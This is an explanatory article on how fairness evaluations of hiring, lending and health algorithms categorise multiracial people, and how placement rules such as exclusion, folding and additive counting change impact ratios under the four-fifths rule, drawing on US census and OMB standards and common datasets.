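# Multiracial people in algorithmic fairness evaluations: how they are categorised and what collapsing the categories does

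## Why multiracial people are hard to place in a fairness evaluation

A group fairness evaluation tests whether an algorithm treats racial groups alike. The evaluator sorts the people in a dataset by race, computes the same statistic for each group and compares the results. Researchers and auditors apply the method to hiring tools, credit scoring, face recognition and the risk scores that courts use. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of racial categories in computer vision, describes group fairness as one of the easiest formal notions of fairness to understand and as a good fit with legal ideas of discrimination.

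Multiracial people, who identify with or are recorded in two or more racial groups, are hard to place in a fairness evaluation because most evaluations require each person to be in exactly one group. An evaluator whose data includes a Black–White applicant must decide how to handle that applicant before computing anything. This decision can change the result, but published evaluations seldom state it.

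### The figures, and the column they depend on

Suppose an employer uses an algorithm to choose whom to interview from 100 White and 100 Black applicants, and 50 people in each group are qualified. The algorithm invites 50 White applicants, of whom 40 are qualified, and 38 Black applicants, of whom 32 are qualified.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (invited, of all applicants) | 50 of 100 = 50% | 38 of 100 = 38% |
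| True positive rate (invited, of the qualified) | 40 of 50 = 80% | 32 of 50 = 64% |
| False positive rate (invited, of the unqualified) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 6 of 50 = 12% |

Each row corresponds to a standard definition of fairness. As defined in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups, equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates. This algorithm fails all three. Auditors often summarise the first row as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here it is 0.38 / 0.50, or 0.76.

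Whether 0.76 is bad depends on the threshold. The usual one is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. Machine-learning researchers have mostly kept the threshold and left out these exceptions. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), for example, defines the "80% rule" only as a ratio of two probabilities that must be at least 0.8.

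The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that calls them unconstitutional but notes that they were still in effect. The federal personnel office (OPM) then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to complete its own rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The statute that allows claims over unequal effects in hiring remains in force, and evaluators can still use 0.8 as a convention even if the guidelines are rescinded.

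The guidelines list the groups for which employers should keep records: Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic of any race, and White other than Hispanic. The list has no multiracial category and no instruction for recording someone who belongs to more than one group.

Fairness metrics usually assume that each person belongs to one group. A selection rate, for example, is written P(D = 1 | A = a), the probability of a favourable decision D for people whose group is a, where A is a dataset column with one value per person. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, pointed out that researchers had studied the formulas closely but had paid comparatively little attention to how the values of A are assigned. Methods designed for more complicated identities often still allow only one value per attribute. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*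 (2025) describes intersectional fairness, which builds a separate group for every combination of attributes such as race and gender. Black women and White women are then in separate groups, but a woman who is both Black and White still needs a single entry under race before the method can place her.

Assigning each person to only one racial group is a habit more than a mathematical necessity. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) measures false positive rates on written comments, each of which may mention several religions. Each comment has a yes-or-no entry for each religion, so a comment about Christians and Jews belongs to both groups. Evaluators could record race in the same way.

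### One more applicant

Suppose the example had a 201st applicant, a Black–White person whom the algorithm invites to interview. If the evaluator drops this applicant, the impact ratio for Black applicants stays at 0.76 and the evaluation covers 200 of the 201 people. Folding, which means reassigning a multiracial person to one of their component groups, raises the ratio to 0.77 if the applicant joins the Black group and lowers it to 0.75 if they join the White group. Counting the applicant in both groups leaves the ratio at 0.76, but the group totals then add up to 202.

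If the one multiracial applicant is counted as a separate group, that group has a selection rate of 100 percent. The four-fifths rule compares every group's rate with the highest one, so a single person sets the benchmark. The impact ratio falls to 0.38 for Black applicants and 0.50 for White applicants, and the algorithm now appears to disadvantage White people too. The guidelines' exception for small numbers covers cases like this, but a script that only divides one rate by another will not apply it.

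*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) finds three of these treatments common in the quantitative social sciences, and calls them Separate, Redistribute and Ignore. It does not list counting a person in every group they report. The paper also notes that multiracial people often have to pick a category that does not apply to them or tick "Other". But "Other" is a poor substitute for a multiracial category. The paper reports that 97 percent of the people who ticked "Other" for race in the 2000 US census also ticked "Hispanic" for origin.

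A larger separate multiracial group does not fully solve the problem either. Axios' *America's hidden race data* cites a study by UCLA's Civil Rights Project that found 57 racial combinations in census data. The study's researchers doubted that a White–Black person and a Japanese–Mexican person share a common mixed-race experience. An average over the whole group may therefore describe very few of the people in it.

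### What "race" refers to

Folding is arbitrary partly because people don't each have one true race that an evaluator could look up. The word "race" covers at least three different facts: self-identified race, which a person reports; observed race, which someone else or a machine assigns to them; and ancestry, which is where their forebears came from. A man with one Black grandparent may mark only White on a job application, while a police officer records him as Black, and neither is wrong. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) objected on these grounds to fairness research that treats race as a fixed attribute, and urged researchers to work with its several dimensions.

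The number of people counted as multiracial depends on whether the count uses identity alone or includes ancestry. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 1.4 percent of respondents called themselves mixed. When Pew also counted people who were multiracial by descent through their parents or grandparents, the share among the same respondents rose about fivefold, to 6.9 percent, according to OpenNews' *A condensed history of multiracial identification in the United States*.

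Observed race is prone to errors and disagreements, which affect some groups more than others. *One Label, One Billion Faces* cites research showing that race estimates in medical records were less consistent for some groups, and that observers perceived Hispanic and Indigenous Americans less consistently than Black or White Americans. Evaluators often cannot tell how the race labels in a dataset were assigned. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The analysts who found it biased against Black defendants took each person's race from the files of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which had five racial categories plus 343 cases under "Other". Benthall and Haynes observe that the long debate over COMPAS largely ignored how the sheriff's office assigned these labels.

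People's answers about their race also change over time. Someone with a White parent and an Asian parent may report both races in one survey and only Asian in another, and Axios reports that people with strong political or community ties are more likely to choose a single race. Carolyn Liebler and colleagues found that some people changed their answers between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, a pattern they named "churning races". Why people switch is less clear. Some researchers, whose work Benthall and Haynes summarise, argue that both self-identified and observed race change with social position, for instance after time in prison or on welfare, but critics attribute that result to measurement error. If race labels do change with social position, the outcome studied in an audit of a lending or sentencing algorithm can affect the labels used to study it.

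### From the one-drop rule to "mark one or more"

The United States government assigned multiracial people to a single racial group long before anyone evaluated an algorithm for fairness. It used hypodescent, which places a person of mixed background in the socially less advantaged of their groups. The health-policy organisation KFF traces this history in *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024). Under slavery, hypodescent ensured that the children of enslaved Black people and their White enslavers remained slaves. Its strictest form, the one-drop rule, classified anyone with a discernible trace of African ancestry as Black, and some states later wrote it into law to support segregation.

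The census did not follow the one-drop rule consistently at first. Census-takers decided each person's race themselves, and from 1850 they had a "mulatto" category for people of Black and White descent. The 1890 census added "quadroon", for people classed as one-quarter Black. The 1900 census dropped these categories, and those of 1910 and 1920 restored "mulatto". The 1930 census removed it permanently, and census-takers were told to record people of Black and White descent as Negro. If a person's parents were of different non-White races, census-takers recorded the father's race.

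Americans began to report their own race to the census in the 1960s and 1970s, but they could choose only one. In 1997, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal statistical standards, allowed people to select several races, and the 2000 census offered everyone that option. *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024, *Sociological Science*) describes the compromise behind this change. A small movement, led mostly by White women married to Black men, wanted a multiracial category for their children. Civil rights groups feared that such a category would shrink the single-race groups and weaken enforcement of anti-discrimination law. Officials settled on "mark one or more", and then counted people who marked White and one minority race as members of that minority for legal purposes.

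So hypodescent, once used to exclude people, stayed in the enforcement statistics, where it now helped to detect exclusion. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Census Bureau, recalled some grumbling about the resemblance to the one-drop rule, but it did not become a public issue because only about 2 percent of the population had marked more than one race.

### The multiracial boom of 2020

The census counted 9 million multiracial people in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020, a rise from 2.9 to 10.2 percent of the population. Starr and Pao argue that this rise, which newspapers reported as a multiracial boom, was largely a statistical illusion, created when the Census Bureau changed how it sorted people's answers into racial categories.

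In 2020, the Census Bureau began asking people who marked White or Black to write in their origins as well. It also began using an algorithm that read up to six of these origins and added another race when an origin did not match the box the person had marked. A person who marked only White and wrote "Argentina" was recoded as White and "some other race". Someone who marked only White and listed Cherokee alongside English and German was recoded as White and American Indian. White people who wrote "South African" were recoded as White and Black, although most South Africans in the United States are White.

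Two findings support Starr and Pao's reading. The bureau's annual survey, the American Community Survey, had put the multiracial share at 3.4 percent in 2019, and the multiracial population could not have tripled in a year. Between 2010 and 2020, the multiracial count also rose by almost 700 percent among people over 65, and by much less among the young. More mixed births, or a new willingness to claim a mixed identity, should have raised the count mainly among the young, as they did between 2000 and 2010.

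A direct test compares the bureau's 2019 survey with its 2021 survey, which used the new census methods. Between the two, the number of Hispanic people counted as White alone fell by about two thirds, and the number counted as White and some other race grew roughly eightfold. In the census, the number of multiracial Hispanics rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, which accounts for about 70 percent of the national increase in multiracial people. Among people counted as both Native and White in the 2021 survey, the largest subgroup had listed no Native ancestry in response to a separate question about ancestry.

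The bureau does not deny that its methods contributed to the rise, as KFF notes, but regards them as an improvement that captures how people identify in more detail. Starr and Pao reply that an origin is not an identity, and their argument seems stronger, at least for people who could have marked two races but marked one. It remains uncertain how much of the rise is artificial. The bureau has not published what the 2020 counts would have been under the old procedure, so Starr and Pao had to use the ancestry question as a stand-in for the write-in origins. And because the form and the algorithm changed together, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Some of the growth was real, but births and changes in how people identify are very unlikely to explain an eightfold rise in two years.

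The recoding can distort fairness evaluations when it is combined with the legal rule from 2000. If a White immigrant from South Africa marks White, the algorithm adds Black, and the enforcement rule then counts this person as Black. An evaluator who uses such counts as a benchmark for hiring would compare Black applicants with a group that includes people who never called themselves Black. The recoding may also inflate recent figures on how many people belong to several groups. KFF's analysis of the 2023 survey finds that 81 percent of American Indian and Alaska Native people identify with more than one racial or ethnic group, against 18 percent of Black people. Even if the algorithm accounts for part of that 81 percent, an evaluator who dropped everyone with more than one affiliation would lose a far larger share of the Native group than of the Black one.

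The next federal standard, from 2024, merges the questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity but leaves open whether a person who marks Hispanic and White has marked two races. In a 2015 trial of a merged question, about 30 percent of Hispanic respondents would have counted as "two or more" if Hispanic counts as a race, and 5.5 percent if only the older racial categories do. The question mostly did not arise in the bureau's report on that trial, which gave figures for each group "alone or in combination" and generally had no row for multiracial people. A Black–White person therefore appeared under both headings.

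## Finding out how the data recorded race

An evaluator can categorise multiracial people only as precisely as the data recorded their race. Before choosing a rule for categorising them, the evaluator needs to know what the form asked, who answered it, and whether anyone merged the answers before releasing the file. A codebook lists a dataset's columns and what each value means but often leaves out how the file was made, so it helps to find the original form as well.

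### One person, four questions

A woman with a Black Dominican father and a White American mother may consider herself Black, White and Hispanic. How a dataset records her race and ethnicity depends on which of four common formats the form used.

| Question format | What she can mark | Which of her three identities the data loses |
|---|---|---|
| Race, choose one | Black, or White, or "Other" | At least two |
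| Race, mark all that apply | Black and White | Hispanic |
| Hispanic or not, then race, mark all that apply | Hispanic; Black and White | None |
| Race and ethnicity combined, mark all that apply | Black, White and Hispanic | None, if she marks all three |

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made the third format the norm for federal data in 1997. It works for this woman, but badly for Hispanic people who do not identify with any of the listed races. OMB (2024) reported that in the 2020 census, 43.5 percent of people who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were in "some other race" alone. An evaluator who loads only the race column will find them in a residual group or among the missing values.

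The combined question largely solves that problem but may create another, because one answer counts as a complete response and the woman can mark Hispanic and stop. Afro-Latino commenters feared that many people would do this. The Census Bureau's 2015 trial of the combined question, with a sample of 1.2 million housing units, found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated size of the Afro-Latino population. But when researchers showed the combined question to Afro-Latino interviewees who had marked both Hispanic and Black at recruitment, about half marked only Hispanic. The trial is the better guide to group totals, but a fairness evaluation uses individual rows, and the interviews suggest that some rows labelled Hispanic belong to people who would also call themselves Black.

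Small changes in wording can also affect how many people report more than one race. OMB's advisers wanted the instructions to include the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group." In later tests, this sentence considerably reduced the number of people who reported more than one, and OMB left it out. Two datasets that both allow several answers can therefore have different multiracial shares if their instructions differ.

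Someone other than the person described often fills in the form. OMB distinguishes self-report from three substitutes: proxy reporting, where someone who knows the person answers for them; record matching, which copies race from an existing record; and observer identification. In household surveys, one member commonly answers for everyone, and a roommate might mark the woman as only Black. Federal statistical surveys must disclose which method they used and how they filled in missing answers. The standard doesn't require this of employers or software vendors, so an evaluator working with their data has to ask for this information.

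### The federal standard

These formats come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which sets the minimum racial categories for US federal data. Many private datasets copy it. The first version, from 1977, had four racial categories and allowed one per person. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) quotes its instruction for people of mixed background, which was to use "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community." That is closer to observed race than to self-identified race, so labels from that period are not a reliable record of how people saw themselves.

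OMB (1997) gave agencies until January 2003 to adopt "mark one or more", so a US dataset collected between those dates may follow either that rule or the older one, which allowed only one race. Agencies had to report at least how many people marked more than one race, which they could do in a single "two or more races" row. They were encouraged, but not required, to report the combinations. The Hispanic question still allowed only one answer, according to OMB's *1997 standards*, a summary of the questions, so someone with one Hispanic parent had to choose between Hispanic and not Hispanic.

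The 2024 revision merged the two questions and raised the number of minimum categories to seven: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. Agencies must treat all seven alike. This overturns a common practice in civil rights reporting, where agencies count everyone who marks Hispanic as Hispanic and give a race only for the rest. Under that practice, agencies would count the woman in the example only as Hispanic and omit her other two answers from the table, even though she gave them on the form.

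For publishing results, the revision describes three approaches, and agencies may use more than one:

- "Alone or in combination" counts the woman as Black, as White and as Hispanic, which is counting in every group.
- "Most frequent multiple responses" gives the larger combinations their own rows, such as Black and White. Her three-way combination would probably fall into the residual row for all other multiracial people.
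- The combined approach puts her in one "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" row, which is a single mixed category.

OMB warns that the third approach can move over half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Pacific Islander, out of those groups' rows. It tells agencies to use that approach only alongside one of the others, and to label merged groups with the names of the groups they contain rather than "other". Fairness evaluations would also benefit from labelling merged groups this way.

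The new categories also change who counts as multiracial. The "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" row includes people who are Hispanic and White. It also includes someone with a Lebanese father and an English mother, whom the 1997 standard counted only as White because its definition of White included people from the Middle East. An evaluator comparing audits from before and after the change could see the multiracial group grow even though nobody's identity had changed.

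The revision also withdrew the OMB guidance behind the 2000 enforcement rule, which counted people who marked White and one minority race as members of that minority. The directive gives no new rule for choosing a single group, so evaluators who still allocate people this way can no longer cite current OMB guidance.

### Where the standard stands in late 2026

The 2024 revision is in force, but most of the data that evaluators use still follows the 1997 version. New federal collections had to comply from March 2024. For existing collections, OMB (2025) moved the deadline from March 2029 to September 2029. The Congressional Research Service's April 2026 summary does not include this change. OMB (2026) then gave the large agencies until March 2027 to submit their compliance plans and did not change the other deadlines.

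The standard may change again before those dates. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported in December that OMB's chief statistician had announced a new review of it. According to *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024), the Census Bureau planned to use the combined question in the 2027 survey, which would have brought it into the data that fairness researchers use most. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that the bureau shelved that plan in May 2026.

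In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a larger change, ending the race question in the census itself in 2030. Its proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), describes race as an immaterial personal characteristic that should not distort the count. Directive 15 would allow this, because it governs how agencies record race but does not require them to record it. The bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey and could take race from government records, but it has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking people, according to Contreras's *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (2026). The comment period closed on November 2. The administration must send Congress its list of census topics by April 1, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

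Record matching can lose more information about multiracial people than about most others. A record from a "choose one" form holds only one race, and copying it into a newer dataset carries that restriction over. If an agency matches several records that disagree about a person's race, it needs a rule for combining them, and that rule would determine who is counted as multiracial. Information about race may also be lost outside the census. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that agencies have begun to remove race questions from other data collections.

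### What common datasets keep

Folktables, a software package popular in fairness research, turns the American Community Survey into prediction tasks, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its standard tasks use a race column called RAC1P. Codes 1 to 8 are for people of one race, and code 9, "two or more races", is for everyone who marked several, including the woman in the example. The package's documentation gives an example that compares code 1 (White) with code 2 (Black), so a researcher who copies it trains a model on data that includes multiracial people but leaves them out of the fairness comparison.

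The survey's public file also contains a yes-or-no column for each major race, a count of the races each person reported, and a separate column for Hispanic origin. An evaluator can use these to recover all three of the woman's identities and apply any placement rule. Another column flags the people whose race the bureau filled in because the answer was missing. Folktables lets users define their own tasks, so adding these columns takes a few lines of code. From 2020 onwards, the race columns also include races that the bureau's algorithm added from write-in answers.

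Nothing similar is possible with UCI Adult, the older income dataset that Folktables was meant to replace. Its 48,842 rows come from the 1994 Current Population Survey, which did not let respondents report more than one race until 2003. The race column has five values: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and Other. The woman would be in one of them, most likely Black, White or Other, and no column would show that she is Hispanic. The file lists each person's country of birth, but this is a poor substitute because most Hispanic Americans were born in the United States. The "Other" group has only 406 people, and the file does not show how many of them had a mixed background.

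US lenders report mortgage data under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public file has five race columns and five ethnicity columns for each applicant, enough to record the woman's answers in full. It also has a ready-made column, "derived_race", that reduces the race answers to one value per application. This column assigns an applicant who reports White and one minority race to the minority race, and puts applicants with two or more minority races in a separate group. It therefore lists the woman as Black, while a separate derived column lists her as Hispanic. If she applies with a husband who is White only, the race of the application becomes "Joint". An evaluator who uses "derived_race" adopts a form of hypodescent, perhaps without knowing it. The file also marks cases where a loan officer judged an applicant's race by sight or surname because the applicant declined to give it.

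Hospital records vary more, because admission desks collect the answers and each hospital has its own list. MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, has one race value per admission, which may differ between a patient's visits. One possible value is "multiple race/ethnicity", but no column records which ones. The National Inpatient Sample, which pools hospital stays from most US states, has no multiracial code. Its single column treats Hispanic as a race, and when a state supplies race and ethnicity separately, Hispanic takes precedence. The woman is therefore recorded as Hispanic in the national file, even if her hospital recorded all three answers.

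Codes change between releases, so an evaluator should check the codebook for the exact year of the data.

### Mixed categories in other countries

The census of England and Wales asks people to choose one ethnic group, but some of the options are combinations. Under "Mixed or Multiple ethnic groups", the 2021 form listed White and Black Caribbean, White and Black African, White and Asian, and any other mixed background. About 1.7 million people, or 2.9 percent of the population, chose one of these. All three named combinations include White. A person with a Black parent and an Asian parent shares the last box with everyone else whose combination is not named, and an evaluator can tell them apart only with the write-in answers. Many published tables then combine all four boxes into "Mixed".

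New Zealand lets people report several ethnic groups and counts them in two ways. In a total-response count, a person who is Māori and European appears in both groups. In a prioritised count, each person appears once, in whichever of their groups comes first in a fixed order: Māori, Pacific peoples, Asian, smaller groups, and European last. This keeps the Māori count complete but understates the groups below it. Someone who is Māori and Samoan is counted only as Māori, so the Pacific population is understated as well as the European one. The national statistics office moved away from prioritised counts after a review in 2004, but health agencies have continued to use them. An evaluator with New Zealand health data should find out which version the file contains, because a prioritised column looks the same as answers to a "choose one" question.

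In Brazil's census, respondents choose one of five categories for "colour or race": white, black, yellow, indigenous and *parda*, which roughly means brown. *Parda* was the largest group in 2022, at 45.3 percent of the population. It is a poor match for multiracial in the American sense, though English-language studies often translate it as "mixed". People who choose it do not say which groups they descend from, and many Brazilians of mixed descent choose white or black. Brazilian law and official statistics often combine *parda* with black into a single Black population (*negra*), which resembles folding. An evaluator can follow that convention or keep the groups apart, but cannot break *parda* down into combinations, because the census never collected them.

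### When the merging cannot be undone

Several signs suggest that a dataset has already collapsed its multiracial categories. The race column may have one value per person and no code for several races, especially in US data from before 2003. Labels such as "non-Hispanic Black" usually mean that Hispanic people were grouped together regardless of race. A "mixed" code without columns for its components means that at least this copy of the data doesn't show which races each person reported. A multiracial share near zero is suspicious in any recent US dataset of reasonable size.

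Agencies and companies often keep people's original answers about race and publish only a simplified column, so an evaluator whose copy lacks multiracial detail should ask for the originals. If they no longer exist, statistical methods can estimate how many multiracial people a group contains but cannot reliably identify which rows describe them.

The evaluator can still report disparities between the groups as recorded, describing a group as "people recorded as Black" rather than "people who are only Black". If outside data roughly indicates how many multiracial people the group contains, the evaluator can also calculate how much they could have affected the result. In the earlier hiring example, the algorithm invited 38 of 100 Black applicants and half of the White applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.76. Suppose the form allowed one answer, and a survey of similar applicants suggests that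 five of the 100 would also have marked White and that none of the White applicants would have marked Black. If the algorithm invited all five, it invited 33 of the other 95, and the ratio for applicants who are only Black is 0.69. If it invited none of the five, it invited 38 of the other 95, and the ratio is 0.80, which just passes the four-fifths rule. The selection rate for the five could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

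## The placement rules, applied to one set of numbers

A placement rule determines which group or groups a multiracial person counts in. Two evaluators with the same data can reach opposite verdicts on an algorithm if they use different rules. Suppose a hiring algorithm screens 8,000 applicants, none of them Hispanic, who could mark every race that described them on the application form.

| Races marked | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
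|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Black only | 1,000 | 410 | 41% |
| Asian only | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Black and White | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Asian and White | 300 | 180 | 60% |

The algorithm's decisions are the same under every rule. The rules differ only in where the evaluator counts the 500 multiracial applicants, about 6 percent of the total.

### Where each rule puts an applicant

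Health researchers have catalogued the placement rules more fully than machine-learning researchers have. *A Mechanism-Driven Approach to Categorizing Multiracial Participants in Biomedical Research* (Forthal, 2025) collects them from methodological work on multiracial categories and studies of racial disparities in depression. A National Academies committee on the use of race in biomedical research commissioned the paper. The table below adds exclusion, which Forthal describes as routine in health studies but does not list among the rules.

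| Placement rule | Forthal's name for it | Where a Black–White applicant goes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | None | Nowhere |
| Single mixed category | "Multiracial", in three variants | A group of all multiracial people |
| Combination groups | "Disaggregated" | A Black–White group |
| Folding into the less advantaged group | "Hypodescent" | Black |
| Folding into the more advantaged group | "Hyperdescent" | White |
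| Folding into the rarest group | "Rarest" | Black, the smaller of the two |
| Best single race | "Best race" | Black or White, as the applicant chooses |
| Counting in every group | "Additive" | Black and White |
| Counting in every group, plus a mixed group | "Additive + Multiracial" | Black, White and the mixed group |

Exclusion can be hard to spot, because a study may create a multiracial group and then leave it out of the main analysis. *Cumulative experiences of racism and mental health outcomes in Colorado minority adolescents* (2026) put everyone who marked two or more categories into one multiracial group, then focused on the larger racial groups on the grounds that the combinations were too varied and each was too small.

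The three variants of the single mixed category differ in how they classify Hispanic people. The "non-Hispanic" variant includes only non-Hispanic people who marked two or more races. The "Hispanic-inclusive" variant includes anyone who marked two or more races, so it adds a Hispanic person who marked Black and White. The "Hispanic-as-race" variant counts Hispanic as a race, so it also adds someone who marked only Hispanic and White.

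The choice between these variants can change a group's result even when its members stay the same. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 White applicants were Hispanic, and the algorithm selected 240 of them. If the evaluator treats Hispanic as a race, these 600 people move from the White group to the mixed one. The White selection rate rises from 50 to 51.1 percent, which lowers the Black impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.80 even though the Black group is unchanged.

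Combination groups need a cut-off, because a long form can produce dozens of combinations with only a few people in each. OMB's *Guidance on Aggregation and Allocation of Data on Race* (2000), the enforcement guidance that the 2024 standard withdrew, kept the four most common two-race combinations, added any other combination that exceeded 1 percent of the relevant population, and put the remaining combinations in a balance category. Forthal also lists a coarser version that only separates multiracial people who marked White from those who did not. In the hiring example, this version would put all 500 multiracial applicants back into one group, since both combinations include White.

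Folding by social advantage requires the evaluator to rank the races using information from outside the data. In the example, Asian and White applicants have the same selection rate, but hypodescent still moves Asian–White applicants into the Asian group because it treats Asian as the less advantaged race in American society. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, one of the best-known audits in the field, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used a form of hypodescent. They studied a program that health systems use to choose patients for extra care, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. They counted any patient who identified as Black as Black, and counted patients as White only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. A Black–White patient was therefore in the Black group, while an Asian–White patient was in neither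 of the two groups they compared. They acknowledge that this approach does not allow them to study people with several racial identities.

Folding into the rarest group gives the same result as hypodescent for every applicant in the example. The two rules can give different results for people who belong to two minority groups. Suppose another 40 applicants marked both Black and Asian, and the algorithm selected 10 of them. Under hypodescent, an evaluator who ranks Black as the less advantaged race would count them as Black, and the Black impact ratio would be 0.72. The rarest-group rule would count them as Asian, because the Asian group is smaller, and the Black impact ratio would be 0.75. OMB's guidance from 2000 told agencies testing for disparate impact to run the analysis with both placements. An agency responding to a complaint was to use the race the complainant said the discrimination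 was based on.

The best-single-race rule leaves the decision to the applicant, but it needs an extra question that few forms include. Forthal cautions that many multiracial people do not identify with a single race and may refuse to pick one, so the evaluator needs a second rule for those who decline. The answers may also depend on the setting. *Studying multiracial adolescents' racial self‐categorization(s)* (Vezaldenos, Grogan‐Kaylor and Rivas‐Drake, 2026) describes how multiracial young people weigh their own experiences, other people's expectations and the context when a survey asks for their race.

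An evaluator cannot work out the result of this rule from group totals alone. Suppose 100 of the 200 Black–White applicants choose Black and 100 choose White. If the algorithm selected 30 from each half, the Black selection rate is 40 percent. If all 60 successful applicants had chosen White, it is 37.3 percent, and if they had all chosen Black, it is 42.7 percent. These extremes are unlikely, but people who choose Black may well differ from those who choose White in ways that affect selection, such as where they live or went to school.

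*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* tested a form of folding that needs neither a ranking nor an extra question. For each person recorded as "Other", its "Redistribute" method finds the person in the remaining groups with the most similar data and copies that person's race. This is partly circular as a rule for evaluation, because features such as education and occupation would determine an applicant's race, and the algorithm under evaluation may use those same features to select applicants.

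Counting applicants in every group they selected keeps all of their answers, but the groups then overlap and need their own statistical methods. In the example, the White, Black and Asian groups would total 8,500 members, although there are only 8,000 applicants. Fractional assignment removes the surplus by splitting each multiracial applicant between groups, so a Black–White applicant counts as half a Black applicant and half a White one. Forthal does not list this method, but *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, a study of US veterans' records, included it among four common ways of converting multiracial answers into single races.

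### The same decisions under each rule

The table shows the Black group's selection rate and impact ratio under each rule. The second-to-last column follows the four-fifths rule and compares the Black rate with the highest rate of any group. The last column always compares the Black rate with the White rate.

| Placement rule | Black selection rate | Highest rate of any group | Black ratio to highest | Black ratio to White |
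|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 41.0% | White and Asian, 50.0% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Single mixed category | 41.0% | White and Asian, 50.0% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Folding into White | 41.0% | Asian, 50.0% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Fractional assignment | 40.0% | Asian, 52.3% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Folding into the minority group | 39.2% | Asian, 53.8% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Counting in every group | 39.2% | Asian, 53.8% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
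| Combination groups | 41.0% | Asian–White, 60.0% | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The algorithm passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.82 and fails with any of the lower ratios. An employer who wanted it to pass could drop multiracial applicants, put them all in one category or count them as White. A critic who wanted it to fail could use any of the other placement rules. Both could do this without changing any records, and if they did not state their placement rule, readers could not tell why their results differed.

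Using combination groups produces the lowest ratio, 0.68, even though this rule leaves the Black selection rate at 41 percent. Asian–White applicants are now a separate group, and their selection rate raises the benchmark from 50 to 60 percent, much as the one multiracial applicant set the benchmark in the earlier example. The ratio for White applicants also falls, from 1.00 to 0.83, although the algorithm treats them as it did before. Because the benchmark group has only 300 people, part of its high rate may also be due to chance.

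Using White applicants as a fixed reference separates a placement rule's effect on the Black group from its effect on the benchmark. Under combination groups, the ratio to White is 0.82, so the drop to 0.68 came entirely from the benchmark. Folding multiracial applicants into the minority group has both effects. Adding Black–White applicants lowers the Black selection rate, which reduces the ratio to White from 0.82 to 0.78. The further fall to 0.73 comes from using the Asian group as the benchmark, because its rate rises to 53.8 percent when Asian–White applicants join it.

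The White reference rate can also change with the placement rule. Counting multiracial applicants in the White group lowers it slightly, to 49.8 percent, which is why counting them in every group gives 0.79 and folding them into the minority group gives 0.78. An evaluator who wants the same benchmark under every rule can define the reference as people who marked only White. However, any fixed reference can hide a disparity with a group that does better. In this example, a comparison with White applicants alone would not show how far the Black group trails the Asian–White group.

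Published studies also mix the rules. *Violent victimization at the intersections of sexual orientation, gender identity, and race*, an analysis of a US crime survey, counted non-Hispanic multiracial people who marked Black as Black because others might perceive them that way. It put other multiracial people in an "other race or multiracial" group, 7.7 percent of the sample, and excluded that group from the analysis. Applying the same mix of folding and exclusion to the hiring example would give a Black impact ratio of 0.78. The mortgage column "derived_race" also mixes rules, combining folding with a separate group.

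### How far folding moves a rate

A short formula gives the effect of folding on any group. Suppose a group has n_S single-race members with selection rate p_S, and the evaluator adds n_M multiracial people with selection rate p_M. The rate of the merged group is the number of people selected divided by the number of members:

(n_S × p_S + n_M × p_M) / (n_S + n_M)

Let w be the multiracial share of the merged group, n_M / (n_S + n_M). The single-race share is then 1 − w, and the merged rate becomes:

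(1 − w) × p_S + w × p_M = p_S + w(p_M − p_S)

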